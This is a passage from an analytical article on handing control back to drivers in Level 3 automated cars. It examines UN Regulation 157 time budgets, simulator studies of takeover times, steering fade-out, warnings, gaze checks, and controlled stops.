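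| 10 s | 306 m | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 15 s | 458 m | Gaze back to normal after the request in Gothenburg |
| 40 s | 1,222 m | Steering and lane position settled after disengagement in Leeds |

For a planned exit, the regulation's minimum notice is shorter than these recovery times. Braking to a stop from 110 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 7.6 seconds and 117 metres. Including the ten seconds before braking starts, a car that brakes this hard can issue its request as late as 422 metres before the exit. A driver who takes over just before braking begins then has 117 metres left, less than four seconds at that speed. The rule prevents the car from driving past the end of its domain, but it doesn't give the driver time to settle. Carmakers can have their cars issue the request much earlier.

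Unplanned events leave even less time. A system approved for 110 km/h must have sensors with a range of at least 110 metres, which the car covers in 3.6 seconds at that speed. A car with only that range can't give the driver six seconds' warning of a stopped lorry. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. Stopping from 110 km/h takes 93 metres at 5 m/s², the braking rate used to set the required sensor ranges.

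### Announcing an ending the car can foresee

For a known exit, the evidence favours an early announcement that tells drivers what to do, like the preparation request in Hasegawa and colleagues' simulator. A car at 110 km/h travels 1.8 km in a minute, so to give a minute's notice the message would have to appear about 2 km before the exit. The takeover request would follow later.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 papers on Level 3 handovers, most of them about requests at a system limit. They conclude that giving drivers too much time can make takeovers inefficient, and that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. This applies mainly when drivers can't see a reason for the request. A message that counts down the distance to a signposted exit is hard to mistake for a false alarm.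 In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15.

Carmakers could also shut off the film on the car's screen when the announcement comes. Regulation 157 requires this only at the takeover request, by which time the driver may have ignored the announcement for a minute. An earlier cut-off would make the announcement harder to ignore, though annoyed drivers could pick up their phones, which the car doesn't control. Even a well-prepared driver still has to check for cars alongside in the last few seconds.

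### How long is long enough?

When the car can't foresee when automated driving will end, the main choice is the time budget. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A 2019 analysis they cite found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

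The three researchers, who work at Delft University of Technology, propose replacing fixed budgets with adaptive ones:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is extra time for steadying the car and for errors in the prediction. It was estimated by subtracting the takeover times reported in ten studies from the time budgets those studies recommended. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer 6.0 seconds, which gives a budget of 8.65 seconds, or 264 metres at 110 km/h.

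The six-second figure may reflect how researchers design experiments more than what drivers need. The review lists 11 studies with recommended budgets, including one that did not report takeover times. Eight of the 11 recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. A study that tests four and seven seconds and finds seven better recommends seven, but it might have recommended ten if it had tested ten. The same problem affects the review's main conclusion, that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse. Only one of the 11 studies tested a budget longer than 15 seconds. It tried up to a minute and settled on ten seconds, partly because the researchers also wanted a quick takeover.

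A time budget based on the driver's first input also doesn't account for whether the driver has finished looking around. A budget of 8.65 seconds would have run out well before drivers' gaze recovered in Gothenburg.

Adapting the time budget to each driver is sensible because drivers vary so much. But takeover times have a long upper tail, and Liang and colleagues warn that a budget based on the average is too short for slow drivers. Adding six seconds to the median time of Eriksson and Stanton's magazine readers gives 12.1 seconds, but the slowest took 21. These drivers were under no time pressure, and some would probably have hurried if asked. Even so, a car that predicts the typical time for a reader would underestimate how long the slowest drivers need.

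The time budget is also limited by how far ahead the car can detect a problem. Seven seconds at 110 km/h requires information about the road 214 metres ahead. Maps or other cars' reports can provide that, but sensors with only the required 110-metre range can't. Regulation 157 allows the car to slow down during a request, which gives the driver more time. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² from the start, it takes 10.9 seconds instead of 7 to cover the 214 metres, but it slows to 32 km/h by the end, which is a hazard to the traffic behind it on a motorway.

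Cues that the system is nearing its limits, such as Hopkins's reliability display, give drivers time to prepare without a takeover request. Under Regulation 157, the signal that shows the system is active must stay constant during normal operation, so a carmaker would need a separate display to show falling reliability. A reliability display would not help with a fault that gives no warning signs.

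### Handing back the steering gradually

The 2014 Leeds experiment showed that drivers make few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after the automation disengages. A car could help by continuing to steer a little, then gradually less as the driver takes over. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) tested this in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, with 16 drivers in a small single-screen simulator at Leeds. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. After five minutes a voice asked the driver to take over, or the driver took over unprompted after completing a set number of searches. Cruise control stayed on throughout, so drivers took back only the steering.

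Drivers put their hands on the wheel and pressed a button, then 2, 7 or 15 seconds later received a message to change lane, sometimes with another car in the blind spot. Until the message, the car gave strong steering support, gave only lane departure assistance, or left the steering entirely to the driver. In some versions the wheel also resisted a turn towards a car in the blind spot.

Crashes during the lane change were 50% less frequent after 15 seconds than after 2 seconds, and 32.5% less frequent than after 7 seconds. The comparison pools all the versions, including the one with no steering support, so it is good evidence for letting drivers hold the wheel for a while before they have to do anything difficult, but much weaker evidence for gradually reducing steering support. The single screen made it hard to see a car in the blind spot, so the crash rates probably don't apply to real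 roads.

The gaze results are ambiguous. When the car had asked for the takeover and was giving strong steering support, drivers' percent road centre was 65%, compared with 74% when they had started the takeover themselves. The difference was not significant (p = .09), and the test treated repeated trials by the same 16 people as independent observations. If the difference is real, drivers may have used the support to look around, as intended. But they also put less effort into steering, and half of them weaved more after one version of the system gave strong support and then removed it completely. Maggi and colleagues suspect that these drivers thought the car was still in control.

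A fading system therefore has to make clear whether the driver or the car is steering, which gives the driver one more thing to check. The regulation allows a limited version, in which the car may make corrective steering inputs after the driver takes over and gradually reduce them. The car may not switch automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed, so an approved Level 3 car couldn't leave cruise control on as Maggi and colleagues' simulator did.

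### Where drivers read, and where the request appears

The Gothenburg drivers had to look down at the instrument cluster to see the countdown, and placing it higher might keep more drivers' eyes on the road. In *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) tested the related question of whether it helps if what drivers read during automation is close to their view of the road.

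The study's 88 drivers, all BMW employees, rode in a moving simulator at 130 km/h with Level 3 automation. Letters and numbers appeared one per second, and drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a number. Some saw the symbols in a head-up display on the windscreen, and others on a tablet near the gear lever, about 60° from the road centre. Half the drivers also had to take over four times during the ride and drive manually for about half a minute each time. After 13 minutes, every driver came round a bend to find two crashed cars 4.8 seconds ahead, and the automation issued a takeover request.

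Drivers who had used the head-up display put their hands on the wheel sooner. Both the display and the earlier takeovers shortened the time to switch off the automation and made steering smoother, with small to medium effects. Drivers who had both were 0.55 seconds faster than drivers who had neither, which is 20 metres at 130 km/h, and their steering varied 37% less.

Dillmann and colleagues excluded 11 people for whom the position of the task had not worked as intended, so their result describes only drivers who keep their eyes where the display is. An earlier study by Radlmayr and colleagues found no benefit from a head-up display during automation. Someone concentrating on a stream of letters in front of the road may see very little of the road behind it. Dillmann's experiment also didn't vary where the takeover request appeared, so we still don't know whether a countdown on the windscreen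 would keep drivers' eyes nearer the road.

A car approved under Regulation 157 should have been able to stop before the crash scene without the driver, because the wrecks were 175 metres away and braking from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres. Experiments like this one, which give drivers a few seconds to avoid an obstacle, are therefore a better guide to Level 2 cars, or to Level 3 cars that have failed, than to a Level 3 handover that goes as planned.

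An audible warning leaves the driver's eyes free. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025) tested spoken warnings on 48 drivers in a Level 2 simulator at 60 mph (97 km/h). The screens went blank for about four seconds. When the view came back, the automation was off, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead, and a lorry blocked the lane on one side. Drivers heard "left" or "right" in the matching ear, or "look" in both ears. The directional word named the free lane in one drive and the lorry's side in the other.

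| Warning | First steering input after the view returned | First input in the right direction | Highest sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free lane | 0.51 s | 94% | 3.59 m/s² |
| Side with the lorry | 0.55 s | 95% | 3.68 m/s² |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% | 4.33 m/s² |

Naming a side saved about 0.4 seconds and made mistakes less likely. Naming the safe side worked about as well as naming the dangerous one, although drivers found it less demanding. An approved Level 3 car that drives faster than 60 km/h should have this information, because it needs side and rear sensors to change lanes in an emergency.

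Drivers also steered sooner after the view returned if the spoken word came up to 0.6 seconds before it. Arabian and colleagues suggest that cars might therefore delay the visual part of a warning, but their own figures indicate that a delay probably doesn't help. The fitted curve for the free-lane warning implies a first steering input about 0.75 seconds after the view returned if the word came at the same moment, and about 0.35 seconds after if the word came 0.6 seconds earlier. Measured from the word, those times are 0.75 and 0.95 seconds, so drivers steered sooner when they could see the road straight away.

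The experiment didn't measure gaze, and the drivers faced the same emergency 48 times, so it hardly surprised them. In an earlier video study that Arabian and colleagues cite, viewers looked at the relevant obstacles and mirrors regardless of the sound. Directional sound may help drivers choose a lane faster without changing where they look.

### Predicting whether the driver is ready

An adaptive handover needs an estimate of the driver's readiness. Liang and colleagues compare the kinds of data a car could use. They rate traffic and road conditions, the automation's settings, and sensors on the wheel and pedals as widely validated, followed by drivers' profiles. They rate cameras that track gaze and devices that record signals such as heart rate as "emerging", but elsewhere in the review they describe gaze signals as consistently validated and ready for use. The lower rating seems safer,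 because they also note that poor light or a blocked view of the eyes can interfere with the cameras.

Knowing where a driver is looking would help a car time its request to take over. It could ask a driver reading a tablet several seconds earlier than one watching the road. Treating gaze as proof of readiness is riskier. The three drivers who hit pedestrians in Lu and colleagues' Munich simulator had their eyes on the road, so they would have passed the attentiveness check in Regulation 157.

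Sun and colleagues' model relies on how the person is already driving, so a car could use it to step in after a bad takeover but not to postpone a takeover.

The next set of rules may define a ready driver more broadly. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) put forward a draft Regulation 185, on the approval of automated driving systems in general. The draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. During negotiations, a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle rules, listed the areas relevant to driving as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. A driver might need to have looked at one or several of these, depending on the situation.

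If one area is enough, a driver who has looked only at the countdown on the instrument cluster could count as ready. Requiring drivers to look at the road ahead and a mirror would be stricter and would match what they need before a lane change, but it would also reward quick glances made only to pass the camera's check. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on carmakers' safety arguments and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed tests with pass marks, so how strict carmakers will be may depend on their own arguments.

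### Should the automation switch off when the driver looks away?

The best argument for cutting out is that it teaches drivers to face the road, as many learned to do in Leeds in 2014. This matters most at Level 2, where only a driver who is watching will notice a silent failure. A separate regulation for Level 2 cars, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), doesn't allow drivers to disengage from driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that letting Level 2 drivers take their hands off the wheel will make them less attentive as the systems improve. If that is right, the car needs a way to get them to look at the road.

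The argument against a cut-out is that it removes support when the driver most needs it. With a ten-second rule, a car at 110 km/h covers 306 metres while the driver is looking elsewhere. If the driver then makes few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, as in Leeds, the car travels another 306 metres with little correction. In the *Adaptive automation* study, distracted drivers who had to steer made larger lane errors, which also supports this argument. Teaching drivers this way also puts other road users at risk, and they didn't choose to take part.

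Drivers could learn the same lesson more safely if the penalty came later. The car would warn a distracted driver while it kept steering, issue a takeover request if the warning failed, stop if the request failed too, and only then withdraw the automation for the rest of the trip. Regulation 157 already does roughly this with unavailable drivers, who must restart the engine to use the system again after a minimum risk manoeuvre. For Level 2 drivers, a carmaker could apply the same penalty after a few ignored warnings. This approach depends on the car steering reliably enough during the warnings, which a Level 2 system can't guarantee. The delayed penalty also hasn't been tested the way the cut-out was in Leeds, and it might teach drivers less than an immediate one.

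Another option is to give drivers practice. The four extra takeovers in Dillmann and colleagues' experiment made drivers slightly faster and steadier in the emergency without penalizing them for looking away. Because the car schedules these takeovers, it could choose quiet stretches of road for them. The drawback is that drivers would have to take over every few minutes for no reason they could see.

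### Escalating alerts and a controlled stop

An alert that grows stronger reaches a driver who is slow, absorbed or half asleep, and the staged request at motorway exits got drivers' eyes on the road faster than a single request did. But it still depends on the driver responding, whereas the controlled stop works without a response and avoids the period after a silent failure when nobody is steering.

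Stopping is also risky. A car that brakes from 110 km/h to a standstill endangers the traffic behind it, even with its hazard lights on. It may stop on a hard shoulder if there is one and the way is clear, but otherwise it has to stop in its own lane. The occupants are then in a stationary car on a motorway, and someone has to drive it away, perhaps the same person who didn't respond to the alerts. Stronger, earlier alerts are worth some annoyance if they prevent even a few of these stops.

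The stop can also hand control to an unprepared driver. Under Regulation 157, a driver can take control during the manoeuvre by grabbing the wheel and looking at the road. Someone who sleeps through ten seconds of alerts and wakes up when the car brakes could do both within a second or two. By then the car may be halfway into another lane, with traffic approaching from behind, and the driver will not have looked in a mirror.
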